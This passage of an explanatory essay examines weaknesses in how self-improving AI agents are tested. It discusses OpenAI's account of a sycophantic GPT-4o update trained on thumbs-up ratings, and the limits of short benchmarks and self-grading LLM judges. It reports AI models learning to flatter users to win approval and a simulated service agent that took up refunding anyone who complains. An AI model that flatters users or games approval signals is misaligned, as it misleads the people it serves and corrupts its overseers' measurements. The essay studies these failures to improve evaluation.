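The A/B test judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in its training, and adding more users wouldn't have fixed this weakness. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test, much as the patrol model did well on the crimes it had sent officers to find. In its first statement, which appears in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, OpenAI said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

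OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good, add sycophancy tests to the release process, have volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. These measures should catch another model that flatters people from the first day. They would be less likely to catch one that is pleasant for a week but makes people dependent on it over six months, because none of the promised tests follows the same users for that long.

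This is the company's own early account. It gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed, so it doesn't show whether they were the main cause or one of several.

### What these tests leave out

The studies are short compared with real use. EvoPathBench has five lessons per stream, and the longest run by Zhao and colleagues had a little over 800 tasks. A customer-service agent with 200 conversations a day would pass that number in its first week. One reason the studies are short is cost. The main EvoPathBench experiments used 1.84 billion tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), which cost about 36,000 yuan at list prices. At the same cost per lesson, with a full set of tests after each one, streams of 800 lessons would cost nearly 6 million yuan.

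Language models also did much of the grading. GPT-4o judged all the safety tests in Zhao's study, including those of agents built on GPT-4o. The researchers report that its verdicts correlate strongly with human ones. Judging errors do little harm to a comparison of the agent before and after learning if they are equally common at both stages, but they can distort it if they change as the agent does. For example, notes might make an agent's plans longer and more orderly. If the judge is more inclined to call orderly plans dangerous, the measured unsafe rate will rise even if the agent would do the same things. People would have to grade a sample from both stages to rule this out.

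The harm studies used models from 2025 or earlier. EvoPathBench used newer ones, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, but it measures trading results, not willingness to do harm. A newer model might refuse more firmly or follow its notes more closely, and the older results don't show which effect would be stronger.

The largest omission in these tests is how people react to the agent. In most of them, the harmful request is the same before and after learning, and nobody responds to what the agent did last time. Customers who discover that an agent gives refunds to anyone who complains will complain more and tell their friends. The simulated service agent did not face this behavior; it drew its own wrong conclusion from one generous rating. Simulated customers could be made to tell each other what the agent does, though this would raise the same doubts about realism as any simulation of people.

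Use by real customers would also reveal actions the company had forgotten to forbid. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between what people want and what they have written down the requirement gap, which they say often becomes visible only in use. In their example, a company realises it wants a human to approve large refunds only after its agent has paid out the first four-figure one.
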